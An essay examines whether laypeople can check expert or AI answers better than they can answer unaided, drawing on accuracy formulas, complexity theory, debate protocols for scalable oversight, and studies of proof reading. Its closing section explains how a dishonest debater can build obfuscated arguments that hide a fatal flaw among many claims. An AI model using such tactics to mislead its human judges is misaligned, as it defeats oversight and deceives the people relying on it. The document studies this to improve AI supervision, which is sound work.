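# Checking a Supplied Expert Answer Versus Answering Unaided With Search

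## The two tasks and how accuracy on them is measured

A person who needs the answer to an expert-level question outside their own field can search the web and work it out, or take an answer from someone else, now often an AI system, and check whether it is right. Many researchers who work on supervising AI expect checking to be easier. If they are right, a person who could not have written a legal opinion or a diagnosis may still be able to judge one, and so may be able to supervise a system that knows more than they do. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, listed "evaluation is easier than generation" among five reasons for optimism about making AI systems do what people intend. Whether this holds for a layperson with a search engine depends a good deal on what "easier" means and how performance is scored.

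### One question, two tasks

Here is an example question in contract law. On Monday a seller posts a letter offering a boat at a stated price. On Tuesday she posts a second letter withdrawing the offer. On Wednesday the buyer posts his acceptance. The withdrawal reaches him on Thursday. Do they have a contract? (A) Yes (B) No

In the first task, answering unaided, a layperson has the question and a search engine but sees nobody else's answer. A layperson here is someone without training in the field, however educated otherwise. They must work out what to search for. With some luck, they learn that under the common law an acceptance sent by post is binding as soon as it is posted. If they think to look, they also learn that a withdrawal counts only once it arrives. Together, these two rules give the correct answer, (A).

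In the second task, checking, the layperson receives a supplied answer, usually with a rationale (the written reasoning behind it), and judges whether the answer is right, with or without search. Suppose the supplied answer is (B), because letters of this kind take effect when posted, so Tuesday's withdrawal ended the offer before Wednesday's acceptance. This rationale is useful because it mentions a posting rule the layperson might never have thought to look up, but it gets the rule wrong, since the rule covers acceptances and not withdrawals. A checker who searches for "posting rule" will find many pages confirming that the rule exists, and may well stop searching before learning that it doesn't cover withdrawals.

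A rationale can both shorten the search and misdirect it, and only measurement can show which effect is larger. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave laypeople both tasks, with questions on topics including surgery and contract law. The supplied answers were right 75% of the time.

### What "easier" can mean

The most modest claim is that checking takes less time. Leike gives an example from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper for it takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing one takes 12 (four reviews of three hours each), but separate review committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. This is good evidence that reviewing is quick but weaker evidence that it is accurate, because the 77% measures agreement between committees, which can agree on a wrong decision.

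A stronger claim is that people who check a supplied answer are right more often than people who answer unaided. Checking could be faster without being more accurate, since someone can accept an answer after ten seconds without checking it at all. It therefore helps to measure speed and accuracy separately, as *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) does. Its participants judged answers that an AI had extracted from science news articles, and about 30% of the answers were wrong. The researchers separately recorded response time, accuracy, confidence and how often participants accepted the answers.

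The strongest claim is that checking is accurate enough to train or supervise an AI. Checking can be more accurate than answering unaided and still fall short of that. *Note on something from the superalignment section of Leopold Aschenbrenner's recent blog*, a forum comment, accepts that evaluating automated safety research is very likely somewhat easier than doing it, but doubts that the difference is large enough to change the prospects for automating that research.

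The accuracy needed depends on the use. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies a judge's verdict as a reward label, the signal used to train a model to favour some outputs over others, and treats the quality of that label as separate from whether the judge recovers the right answer. Other schemes split a hard judgement into smaller ones. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), splitting helps as long as people find the pieces easier to judge correctly than the whole, but experts are likely to still disagree on some pieces.

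### The accuracy of a checker

For a question with two options, exactly one of them right, three numbers fix a checker's accuracy. Let *q* be the share of supplied answers that are right, *a* the share of right answers the checker accepts, and *r* the share of wrong answers the checker rejects. Then

*A* = *q*·*a* + (1 − *q*)·*r*

The first term counts right answers accepted, and the second counts wrong answers rejected. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) bases its analysis of people overriding AI recommendations on the same sum in different notation. Accepting every answer, which anyone can do without reading the question, gives *a* = 1 and *r* = 0, so the always-accept score is *A* = *q*.

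Suppose a checker accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 30% of wrong ones. If three quarters of the supplied answers are right, the checker scores 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 75%. Accepting every answer would also score 75%. If half the supplied answers are right, the same checker scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60%.

| Supplied answers that are right (*q*), also the always-accept score | Checker's accuracy | Gain over always accepting | Right answers among those the checker accepts |
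|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | +10 points | 56% |
| 75% | 75% | 0 | 79% |
| 90% | 84% | −6 points | 92% |

This checker accepts 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, so they can tell the two apart, but only weakly. Checking improves accuracy only when the checker rejects more wrong answers than right ones, that is, when (1 − *q*)·*r* is larger than *q*·(1 − *a*). For this checker, the two sides are equal at *q* = 0.75. When *q* is higher than that, they would be more accurate if they accepted every answer without checking.

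The last column matters for training and supervision because an accepted wrong answer goes into use or into the training data, whereas a rejected right answer may only require another attempt. Filtering with this checker raises the share of right answers from 50% to 56%, or from 75% to 79%, and few people would want to build a training signal on so small an improvement.

### Reading the results of an experiment

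A single accuracy figure is therefore a poor measure of how well people check. In the table, the 60% includes ten points added by checking, even though it is lower than the 75%, to which checking added nothing. Readers can see this only if the results are split by whether the supplied answer was right.

Schoeffer and colleagues show that people can reach the same overall accuracy by relying on an AI in very different ways. If seven of ten recommendations are right, a person can reach 70% by accepting all ten, or by accepting only four right ones and rejecting the other six, three of which were right. In their reanalysis of an earlier experiment, participants who saw the AI's recommendations with static explanations made correct decisions 61.5% of the time, compared with 67.4% for the AI alone. Split by whether the recommendation was right, the figures work out to participants accepting about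 85% of the right recommendations and about 87% of the wrong ones, so they could not tell the two apart.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends the same split after three studies. In one, participants who saw explanations written by a language model often agreed with the AI when it was right but were the least likely to recover from its errors when it was wrong, although the differences between explanation formats were not statistically significant.

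The always-accept score should appear beside every result. Beating it on a handful of questions proves little, because a person can do so by chance. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that someone who accepts seven of those ten recommendations at random will beat the AI's 70% about 18% of the time. Matching the score doesn't show good judgement either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reserves the term "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. This excludes someone who accepts every answer from an accurate system, however well they score.

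Comparing checking with answering requires another group, who answer the same questions unaided. Suppose that group scores 65%. The checker above is more accurate than the group at *q* = 0.75 and less accurate at *q* = 0.5, with no change in skill on either side. Whether checking "gives more accurate verdicts" can therefore depend entirely on how good the supplied answers were.

The two baselines can also differ widely. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) report in *Human-AI Complementarity* that an AI fact-checker judged sentences correctly 87.7% of the time, against 75.1% for individual people searching without its help. An assisted person who scored 82% would do better than people working alone but worse than someone who copied the AI. The unaided baseline also depends on whether raters are scored individually or as a group, since a majority vote among several raters reached 80.6%. *A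 Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) adds an upper limit, which is the score of someone who made the best possible use of the information in both the person's own prediction and the AI's recommendation.

Experimenters often choose *q* themselves. In consultancy, one adviser argues for one answer to a judge. Researchers commonly assign the adviser the right answer half the time, so a judge who always accepts the adviser's answer scores 50%. In open consultancy, the adviser argues for the answer it believes, so *q* is the adviser's accuracy. Recchia and colleagues point out that an even split gives equal statistical power for the cases where the adviser is right and the cases where it is wrong, but cannot reproduce how people meet a capable AI, knowing that it is usually right.

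That difference matters because *a* and *r* are not fixed traits of a person. Schoeffer and colleagues review earlier work which found that people soon rely too much on highly reliable automation and too little on unreliable automation. I would therefore not expect a sound forecast from measuring *a* and *r* with answers that are right half the time and then putting *q* = 0.95 into the formula.

### What the person would have done otherwise

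Even the split figures don't show whether the supplied answer caused a checker's error. A checker who accepts a wrong answer may already have believed it. Over-reliance, in the strict sense, means accepting a wrong answer that one would have avoided had it not been supplied, so measuring it requires estimating what the person would have said alone.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses one method, in which each participant answers, sees the AI's advice and answers again. A switch from a right answer to a wrong one counts as over-reliance. Anchoring usually means staying closer to a supplied answer than the evidence warrants, but a drawback of this method is that people can also anchor on their own first answer and resist good advice along with bad.

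The alternative is to estimate the missing answer from a control group, as *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does for some of its data. If 60% of the control group disagree with the AI on a question, but only 45% of those who saw its advice disagree, then the advice reduced disagreement by 15 of a possible 60 percentage points, an acceptance rate of 25%. Averaged over the questions the AI got wrong, this rate measures over-reliance without requiring anyone to give a first guess.

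### Questions with more than two options

The formula relies on the fact that rejecting one option in a two-option question selects the other. With four options, a checker who rightly rejects the supplied answer must still choose among three, and with an open question any other answer remains possible. Schoeffer and colleagues therefore limit their framework to two-option decisions when they infer which acceptances and overrides were correct.

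One can extend the formula with a further number, *g*, the chance that a person who has rightly rejected a wrong answer goes on to find the right one:

*A* = *q*·*a* + (1 − *q*)·*r*·*g*

With two options, *g* is 1. With four options and a blind guess among the remaining three, *g* is one third, and the accuracy of the checker from the table at *q* = 0.5 drops from 60% to 50%, the same as always accepting. To do better than a blind guess, the checker has to work on the question itself, which is the answering task again, though perhaps made easier by having one fewer option to consider.

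An experimenter can avoid this by asking only whether the supplied answer is right. The original formula then gives the share of correct verdicts for any number of options. But this score can't be compared with an unaided score on the same questions, because random guessing gets half the verdicts right but only a quarter of four-option answers.

### Where the evidence comes from

No single line of research measures all of these quantities. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work a problem takes, compares the work of finding a solution with the work of verifying one. This comparison is relevant to time, but only indirectly to a layperson reading a rationale. The makers of expert-level tests keep records of their validators, people who try out a question by answering it or reviewing its official answer.

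Controlled experiments come closest to comparing the two tasks directly. They include trials of search with and without a supplied answer, debates in which two advisers argue for opposing answers before a judge, and sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do and experts then score the result. Observing everyday use shows whether people check answers when no experimenter has asked them to. AI developers also collect both kinds of work from people to train models. People write demonstrations, which are answers for the model to imitate, and make preference comparisons, in which they judge which of two outputs is better.

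## What complexity theory proves about checking answers

The belief that checking is easier than answering owes much to complexity theory, especially the problem classes P and NP. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) compares answers that a person can easily work out to P, and answers that a person can easily check to NP. The mathematics is exact, but it applies only to particular kinds of problem and an idealised checker.

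### Certificates and the class NP

To find out whether 8,633 has a divisor between 2 and 90, someone working unaided can try the primes in order until reaching 89, the 24th prime and the first that divides it. Someone given 89 with the question needs only one division, which gives 97 with no remainder. The number 89 is a certificate, meaning information that lets a checker confirm a yes-answer without repeating the search.

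NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every yes-answer has a short certificate that a checker can test quickly, and no certificate passes the test when the answer is no. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the certificate's length and the number of steps in the test grow polynomially, which is no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Checking supplied factors saves little work over finding them for 8,633, but the saving becomes enormous for larger numbers. According to *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, if someone multiplies two 1,000-digit primes, confirming the two factors takes a split second, but finding them is practically impossible.

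P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time without a certificate. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that NP also contains problems that no algorithm can solve in polynomial time. For example, checking a completed Sudoku grid of any size takes one pass through its rows, columns and boxes, but if P ≠ NP, no fast method can complete every grid. P ≠ NP does not imply that every NP problem that looks hard is hard, so factoring might still turn out to be easy.

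*AI and P vs NP problem* (The News International, 2026) still listed P vs NP as unsolved on 28 November 2026. Earlier that month, AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI had proved VP ≠ VNP, a counterpart of P ≠ NP about computing polynomials with additions and multiplications. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that Varun Kanade at Oxford thinks P vs NP still needs new methods.

A proof of P ≠ NP would be about the hardest cases of a problem, and the cases people meet in practice may be easier. According to *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), AI and other advances already provide most of the benefits people hoped for from P = NP, while cryptographic codes remain unbreakable. If so, finding an answer may be only a little harder than checking one for many useful questions, even if P ≠ NP.

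### Problems where checking is the harder task

A problem is in NP only if its solutions are easy to check, so the asymmetry between finding and checking solutions may not hold for problems outside NP. Even within NP, the definition guarantees certificates only for yes-answers. A completed grid proves that a Sudoku has a solution, but nobody knows a kind of short certificate that works for every Sudoku with no solution. Some problems have certificates for both answers. In linear programming, for example, a solver can supply a proof that no solution exists.

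Checking an answer can also be harder than producing one. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. If a perfect halting checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the verdict, looping forever if the verdict is "halts" and stopping if it is "never halts". The checker would be wrong about this program either way, so no perfect checker can exist.

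The writer in this example has an advantage because the writer can choose an easy program, while the checker must handle any program submitted. A customer could offset this advantage by refusing every program that doesn't plainly halt, including some good ones. But a dishonest supplier could then search for programs that appear to halt and don't. The customer would need help from someone who can point out the flaw, and confirming a flaw that someone else has found is often much easier than finding it.

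When a question has one right answer, an algorithm never needs to do much more work to check a supplied answer than to answer unaided, because it can set the supplied answer aside, solve the problem and compare the two answers. The same limit applies to people only if they can set the supplied answer aside.

### Questioning an untrusted prover

A certificate is a single message that the checker reads without asking questions. In an interactive proof, the checker is a weak verifier who can question a far more capable prover, who may be lying. A good protocol has completeness, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, and soundness, meaning that no prover has more than a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false one.

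Here is a simple example. A prover claims that two socks have different colours, and the verifier is colour-blind.

1. The verifier holds one sock in each hand and lets the prover see them.
2. The verifier hides both hands and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the socks.
3. The verifier shows the socks again and asks whether they have changed places.
4. The two repeat this 20 times, and the verifier accepts the claim only if every reply is right.

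The prover can always reply correctly if the colours differ, but can only guess if the socks are identical, and the chance of 20 correct guesses is about one in a million. The verifier therefore gets good evidence about the colours without seeing them, but only because the prover cannot see the coin.

Interaction greatly expands what a verifier can check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) cites the central theorem, IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems a polynomial-time verifier can settle by questioning one prover with unlimited computing power. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. A related result, the PCP theorem, shows how to rewrite an NP certificate so that a verifier that reads only three randomly chosen bits of it has a real chance of catching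 an error.

These theorems apply only to mathematically precise tasks, because their proofs depend on the inner steps of the computation. The fairness of a contract clause cannot be defined that precisely, so an AI developer can only ask people for their judgement. Theorists model those people as an oracle, a black box that returns answers without revealing how it reached them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem are both false once a computation may consult a black box.

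### Adding a second prover

Debate avoids this problem. In the version that Irving and colleagues proposed, the two advisers are AI systems that take turns making short statements. To analyse these debates, the researchers replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm *H*. The first debater, Alice, argues for "yes" and the second, Bob, argues for "no". *H* can settle harder questions when the debaters make more statements.

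| Statements before the verdict | When the answer is yes | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | *H*(question) accepts | P |
| One | Alice has a statement that *H* accepts | NP |
| Two | Alice has a statement that *H* accepts whatever Bob replies | Σ₂P |
| Polynomially many | Alice has a winning strategy | PSPACE |

Their example is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She must divide her total between the two halves of the range, and she gives 15 below 50, which is right, and 11 from 50 to 99, which is one too many. Bob points to the second half. Alice must now split the 11 in the same way, so at least one of her new counts must be too high, and Bob points to that half. After about seven splits in all, they reach a single number, perhaps 91, which Alice must call prime. The judge finds that 91 is 7 × 13, and Bob wins.

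The judge has done a few additions and tested one number. For the primes below 2¹⁰⁰, a debate would need about 100 splits, while the best counting method Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2⁵⁰ (about a million billion) steps.

Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play by the debaters gives the right answer. Optimal play requires that Bob always know which half contains the error and that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results analogies only. They consider whether lying is harder than refuting a lie to be an empirical question when the judge is human, and later experiments with human judges have tested this.

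### Cheaper and safer debates

In the original theorem, an honest debater may need exponential time to win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues removed that requirement in 2023 with doubly-efficient debate. One debater writes out the whole computation, the other points to one step to dispute, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. If human judgements are consistent, the judge needs a fixed number of them, however long the computation is.

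The method also works when people disagree, provided that small shifts in their judgements don't change the result much. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she leaves out a study because she estimates that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters judge whether the study has a clear flaw. Alice wins if the share who say it does is close enough to 75%.

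The drawback is that Alice must write an argument that people could, with enough time, check from start to finish. The human answers also define what is correct, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when some of those answers are wrong.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge needs to read at most log₂ *m* + 3 bits of the debate to check a computation of *m* elementary logical operations. Most of those bits give the position of the step that Bob disputes, and the other three give that step's output and its two inputs. A million operations would need about 23 bits. The bound again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and it doesn't measure the time or skill a person needs to understand the bits.

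A dishonest debater can also split an easy question into parts so that one part is false but neither side can tell which. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) address this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. In their protocol, Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into parts, but Bob, the estimator, now only gives the probability that each part is true. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that part. She earns a reward only if she is right about the direction of his error, and the reward is larger when the error is larger.

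Suppose Alice has hidden one false part among ten, and neither she nor Bob knows which it is. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true part, so his estimate will probably be off by only ten percentage points and she gains little. If she hides the flaw again among ten smaller parts, his error shrinks to about one percentage point.

Bob can defend himself this way against any dishonest prover, but the guaranteed bound on his computation includes a factor of 2³ᵏ, where *k* is the number of parts in a split. With ten parts, that factor is about a billion, so the result is useful mainly when each split has few parts.

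An honest Alice must also meet a condition called stability. If each part of her argument has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρε chance of changing, for some modest number ρ. A conclusion that two thirds of studies support meets this condition with ρ = 4, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority. A proof with 1,000 essential steps has ρ = 1,000, because one wrong step can invalidate it. The protocol may therefore reject sound but unstable arguments, which lowers the share of right answers it accepts. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects the definition.

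All these protocols need a second AI that is able and willing to expose the first. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, show when a single prover is enough. Their main condition is robustness, meaning that the result stays the same if a small fraction of the human judgements are wrong. If changing a result takes errors in at least 5% of the judgements, a dishonest prover must falsify at least that many, and 60 random spot checks would catch at least one false judgement about 95% of the time. The full protocol is more complicated because later questions may depend on earlier answers. Without robustness or some other special structure, a single false judgement can change the result, and earlier work that Chen and colleagues cite proves that no efficient single-prover protocol covers every such case.

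### When the verifier makes mistakes

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) comes closer to describing a person checking an AI's answer. The prover is a large language model (LLM) with unlimited computing power, and the verifier is a person who has time for a limited number of checks and sometimes carries one out wrongly. The claim stays fixed, and the person rejects it as soon as one check fails or when the checks run out.

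The guarantee requires three numbers for each check:

- *p* is the most often that a false claim would pass the check if the person carried it out correctly.
- *c* is the least often that the person carries it out correctly.
- *h* is the least often that an honest LLM supplies what the check needs.

A false claim then passes a check with probability at most

*f* = 1 − *c*(1 − *p*)

The person starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it by 1/*f* after each passed check. They accept the claim when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest risk of accepting a false claim that they will tolerate. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most δ, however the LLM adapts its replies. If an honest LLM is defending a true claim and there is time to reach the threshold, the person accepts with a probability of at least the product of *h* × *c* over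 all the checks. Each extra check reduces the risk of accepting a false claim but also gives a true claim another chance to fail.

This method suits checking a large matrix multiplication. Instead of redoing the multiplication, a person can multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random list of zeros and ones and compare the results. A wrong product passes at most half the time, so *p* = 0.5. With assumed values for human effort and reliability, five such checks accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a right one at least 91% of the time. Redoing the multiplication with the same effort gives 6.2% and 94%, which misses the 5% target for false acceptance. With half the assumed mental load, however, redoing it also meets both targets.

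Random checks save work only when each has a good chance of exposing an error, so they work much worse for a conference schedule. Suppose the schedule must satisfy 100 requirements, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once, and the organiser checks one at random each time. If only one requirement fails, a correct check misses it 99% of the time. With *c* = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the organiser needs more than 300 passed checks. The guaranteed chance of accepting a good schedule after that many checks is below 0.9³⁰⁰, which is practically zero. Going through the full list twice would take 200 checks and miss a conflict 1% of the time, if the organiser's mistakes were independent.

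The paper has no data on human checkers, but it reports simulations in which one LLM questioned another without using the prescribed checks or the evidence score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, a weaker Anthropic model accepted 67% of a stronger one's right initial answers and 15% of its wrong ones, counting only answers that never changed. On harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the weaker model accepted 25% of the same stronger model's right answers and 32% of its wrong ones, so questioning no longer helped it tell them apart.

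### What the theorems assume of the verifier

- The verifier executes each step without error. In the debate about primes, a judge who mistakes 91 for a prime gives Alice the win. Zhang and colleagues allow for mistakes, but *c* must hold even when the LLM words its replies to cause them, so an average success rate from a group of users would not be enough.
- The verifier knows what makes a step valid. The judge of the prime debate needs to know what a prime is and that the counts for the two halves must add up to the total.
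- The verifier can pose questions that the prover cannot predict. A prover who could see the coin would pass every round of the sock test. In a debate, Bob decides where to look, so the judge depends on his skill in place of a coin.
- The verifier has a specification to check against, such as the rules of Sudoku or the organiser's 100 requirements. Where human judgement replaces the specification, as in doubly-efficient debate, the theorem guarantees a verdict that agrees with that judgement, even if the judgement is wrong.

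## How a layperson's check of a rationale differs from a formal check

In complexity theory, a certificate contains everything the verifier needs, and the verifier follows a fixed procedure without error. A layperson reading an expert's rationale has neither advantage. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of debates that OpenAI researchers held before non-expert judges in 2019, includes this physics question: an ice cube with a large air bubble inside it is floating in a glass of water. When the ice melts, does the water level fall, stay the same or rise? Here are two invented rationales for it.

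- It stays the same. A floating cube pushes aside its own weight of water. Once melted, it is that weight of water, so it exactly fills the space it had pushed aside.
- It falls. The bubble makes the cube bigger. When the ice melts, the air escapes and the space it took up disappears, so the level drops.

The first is right, but a layperson could easily prefer the second.

### What a rationale leaves to its reader

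The right rationale leaves out some steps. It doesn't mention that the air in the bubble weighs almost nothing, or that the glass must hold fresh water (in salt water the level would rise slightly). An expert fills such gaps without noticing them. *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (Inglis and Alcock, 2012) divides this work into three tasks: noticing that a step needs a justification, working out which one the author had in mind, and judging whether it holds. A layperson who has never heard that salt matters will fail at the first task without knowing it.

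The rationale also rests on a premise from physics, that a floating object pushes aside its own weight of water. As with the posting rule for contracts, a layperson can more easily confirm through a search that the principle exists than that it settles this question.

The wrong rationale is harder to deal with because each of its claims is true. The bubble does make the cube bigger, and the air does escape. But all of the extra size is above the waterline, so losing it changes nothing. The mistake is to compare the size of the whole cube when only the part under water counts. Barnes and colleagues often saw dishonest debaters break a problem down in the wrong way and then make individually true claims that led to the wrong answer. A reader who checks claim by claim will accept such an argument. Someone checking a Sudoku is given the rules, but to reject this argument the reader needs to know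 how a physicist would set the problem up, which is part of the expertise they lack.

Readers can question a chatbot about its rationale, which they can't do with a printed one, but they have to know what to ask, and the replies come from the same source as the answer.

### How reading errors add up

Even a reader who understands every step will misjudge some of them. Suppose, as an invented example, that a rationale has 20 steps and at most one of them is flawed. The reader judges each step separately. They spot a flawed step 60% of the time and wrongly flag a sound one 5% of the time, which sounds respectable for someone outside the field. The chance that they flag at least one step is

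- in a sound rationale, 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%
- in a flawed rationale, 1 − 0.4 × 0.95¹⁹, or about 85%

A flag from this reader is therefore weak evidence that a rationale is flawed. If half of all rationales are flawed, only 57% of the ones this reader flags will be. The 85% also overstates how often the reader finds the real flaw, because in about 25 of those 85 cases the reader missed it and objected only to sound steps.

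Suppose that the reader rejects every rationale in which they flag something, and that three quarters of the supplied answers are right and come with sound rationales. The reader then judges 48% of the answers correctly, but would judge 75% correctly by accepting them all. Of the answers the reader accepts, 88% are right, but the reader accepts fewer than a third of all answers. This might be good enough for filtering training data, but it is of little use to a patient who has a single diagnosis to judge.

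Length makes this worse, even though the reader's skill at each step stays the same.

| Steps in the rationale | Reader flags something in a sound one | Reader flags something in a flawed one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 67% |
| 20 | 64% | 85% |
| 100 | 99% | nearly 100% |

A layperson who flags a step because they don't know some fact about the field will usually flag it again on rereading. Interactive proofs get their reliability from repeating a check with fresh random choices, which rereading doesn't provide. If the second reading were independent of the first, a reader who dropped every objection they didn't raise again would object to only 5% of sound 20-step rationales and still catch 39% of flawed ones. That calculation leaves out missing steps, which a reader going line by line can't flag.

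### How well students judge proofs

Nobody has measured these per-step rates for laypeople reading, say, legal opinions. The closest evidence comes from research on mathematics students who judge whether arguments are proofs. Their task should be easier than a layperson's, because mathematics has clearer standards than most fields, the arguments are only a few lines long, and the students have some training.

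Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, interviewed eight undergraduates a few weeks into a course on writing proofs. The students first tried to prove that if *n*² is divisible by 3, then so is *n*, and two succeeded. They then judged four arguments by earlier students, only one of which was a proof, making 32 judgements in all.

At first, 46% of the students' judgements were correct, 25% were wrong, and the students were unsure about the rest. By the end of the interview, 81% were correct. In between, the students reread all four arguments, and the interviewer, who taught their course, asked them questions and kept them thinking without revealing which arguments were proofs. Selden and Selden attribute most of the improvement to these exchanges, which a reader working alone would not have.

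Rejecting all four arguments without reading them would have scored 75%, so the students' final score of 81% does not by itself show that they could tell the real proof from the flawed arguments. Between the first reading and the end, the number of students who accepted the real proof rose from five to all eight, and correct rejections of the flawed arguments rose from 10 to 18 of 24 judgements. The students therefore did learn to tell the arguments apart, but eight people and one theorem are too few for a precise estimate.

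The argument that fooled the most students at first assumed that *n* is a multiple of 3, so that *n* = 3*m*, and derived *n*² = 9*m*² = 3(3*m*²). The algebra is correct, but the argument shows that *n*² is a multiple of 3 whenever *n* is, and the theorem was the converse, that *n* is a multiple of 3 whenever *n*² is. On first reading, four students accepted the argument and two rejected it. One said she liked it and could see it better than the other arguments. Students checked notation and algebra line by line, and most of the errors they found were in those details. Few commented on whether the argument as a whole proved the theorem.

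Inglis and Alcock gave the same four arguments, and two more, to 18 first-year students and 12 research mathematicians while a camera tracked their eyes. The mathematicians reliably rejected the three arguments that had clear mistakes, but the students did not. Both groups took about the same time overall, so the students weren't just rushing. The students spent 55% of their time on formulae, compared with 45% for the mathematicians, who spent more time on the words, where most of the logic is. The mathematicians also looked back and forth between neighbouring lines more often, which Inglis and Alcock interpret as working out the unstated justification for each step.

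The researchers don't report how many answers each group got right, because there may be no agreed right answer for the other three arguments. The mathematicians split six to six on one of these. One mathematician objected that it left out its starting definitions of the logarithm and the exponential function, and another thought it was probably valid but relied on many hidden assumptions. In an earlier study, Weber (2008) found that all eight mathematicians agreed on two of the Seldens' four arguments, while one or two dissented on each of the others. If experts can differ over how much a short proof may leave unstated, a layperson has no fixed standard to check it against.

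Later work by Weber, which Inglis and Alcock review, suggests that successful undergraduates know roughly what a proof is but often can't tell valid proofs from invalid ones. Few thought that a handful of examples could prove a theorem, but many accepted invalid chains of deduction. Telling people to read critically may not help much. *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension* (Panse, Alcock and Inglis, 2018) reports that experts and novices were asked to check one proof and to understand another, and that there were negligible differences in how they read the two.

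### Obfuscated arguments

The students were judging honest mistakes. A supplied answer may also come from a person or system that is trying to persuade, as in the OpenAI debates. In each debate, two people who understood the physics stood in for the AI systems, and only one argued honestly. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require careful conceptual thinking but little calculation. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. The early free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with very capable judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, changed what they said their words had meant, and steered attention away from their weak points.

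The researchers tightened the rules by making each round focus on one disputed claim and letting a debater cross-examine the opponent about exactly what an earlier statement had meant. To get judges who were careful readers but not physicists, they required each judge to answer five out of five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. These changes stopped most of the evasion. The remaining problem was what Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), call obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater gives a long argument that contains a fatal flaw but is built so that neither debater knows where the flaw is.

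Their logical example shows how to construct one. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim *F*. They choose some statement *A* that is about as likely to be true as false, and make two claims:

1. *A* is true.
2. If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

Exactly one of these is false. If *A* is true, the second claim is false, because *F* is false. If *A* is false, the first claim is false and the second is true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The debater can split each claim again in the same way, giving four claims with exactly one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and one of them is false. The honest debater knows that *F* is wrong, but can only say that each claim has about a 0.1% chance of being false. A judge who examined 50 claims at random would find nothing wrong 95% of the time.

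In ordinary language, the method is less precise. The debater picks a sub-claim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. The sub-claim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer if the judge accepts it. After many repetitions, the debater has made several false claims that help their case, but nobody can identify which ones are false.

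A judge can't rely on length and complexity to recognise such arguments, because the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out for the same kind of physics question were long too. Two of them had around 30 claims each when less than half expanded. To side with the honest debater at the end of a branch, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect. The reader in the 20-step example falls well short of that, wrongly flagging one sound step in 20.

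An expert often has a short reason for an answer, but a layperson can't check it because it relies on concepts that took years to learn, or on a sense, gained from many similar problems, of which approach will work. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write down, in reasonable time, an argument for that confidence in steps a layperson can verify. The same gap may exist for AI systems. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a computation can be short in a form that an AI could judge but far too long to write out in a form that a person could judge.

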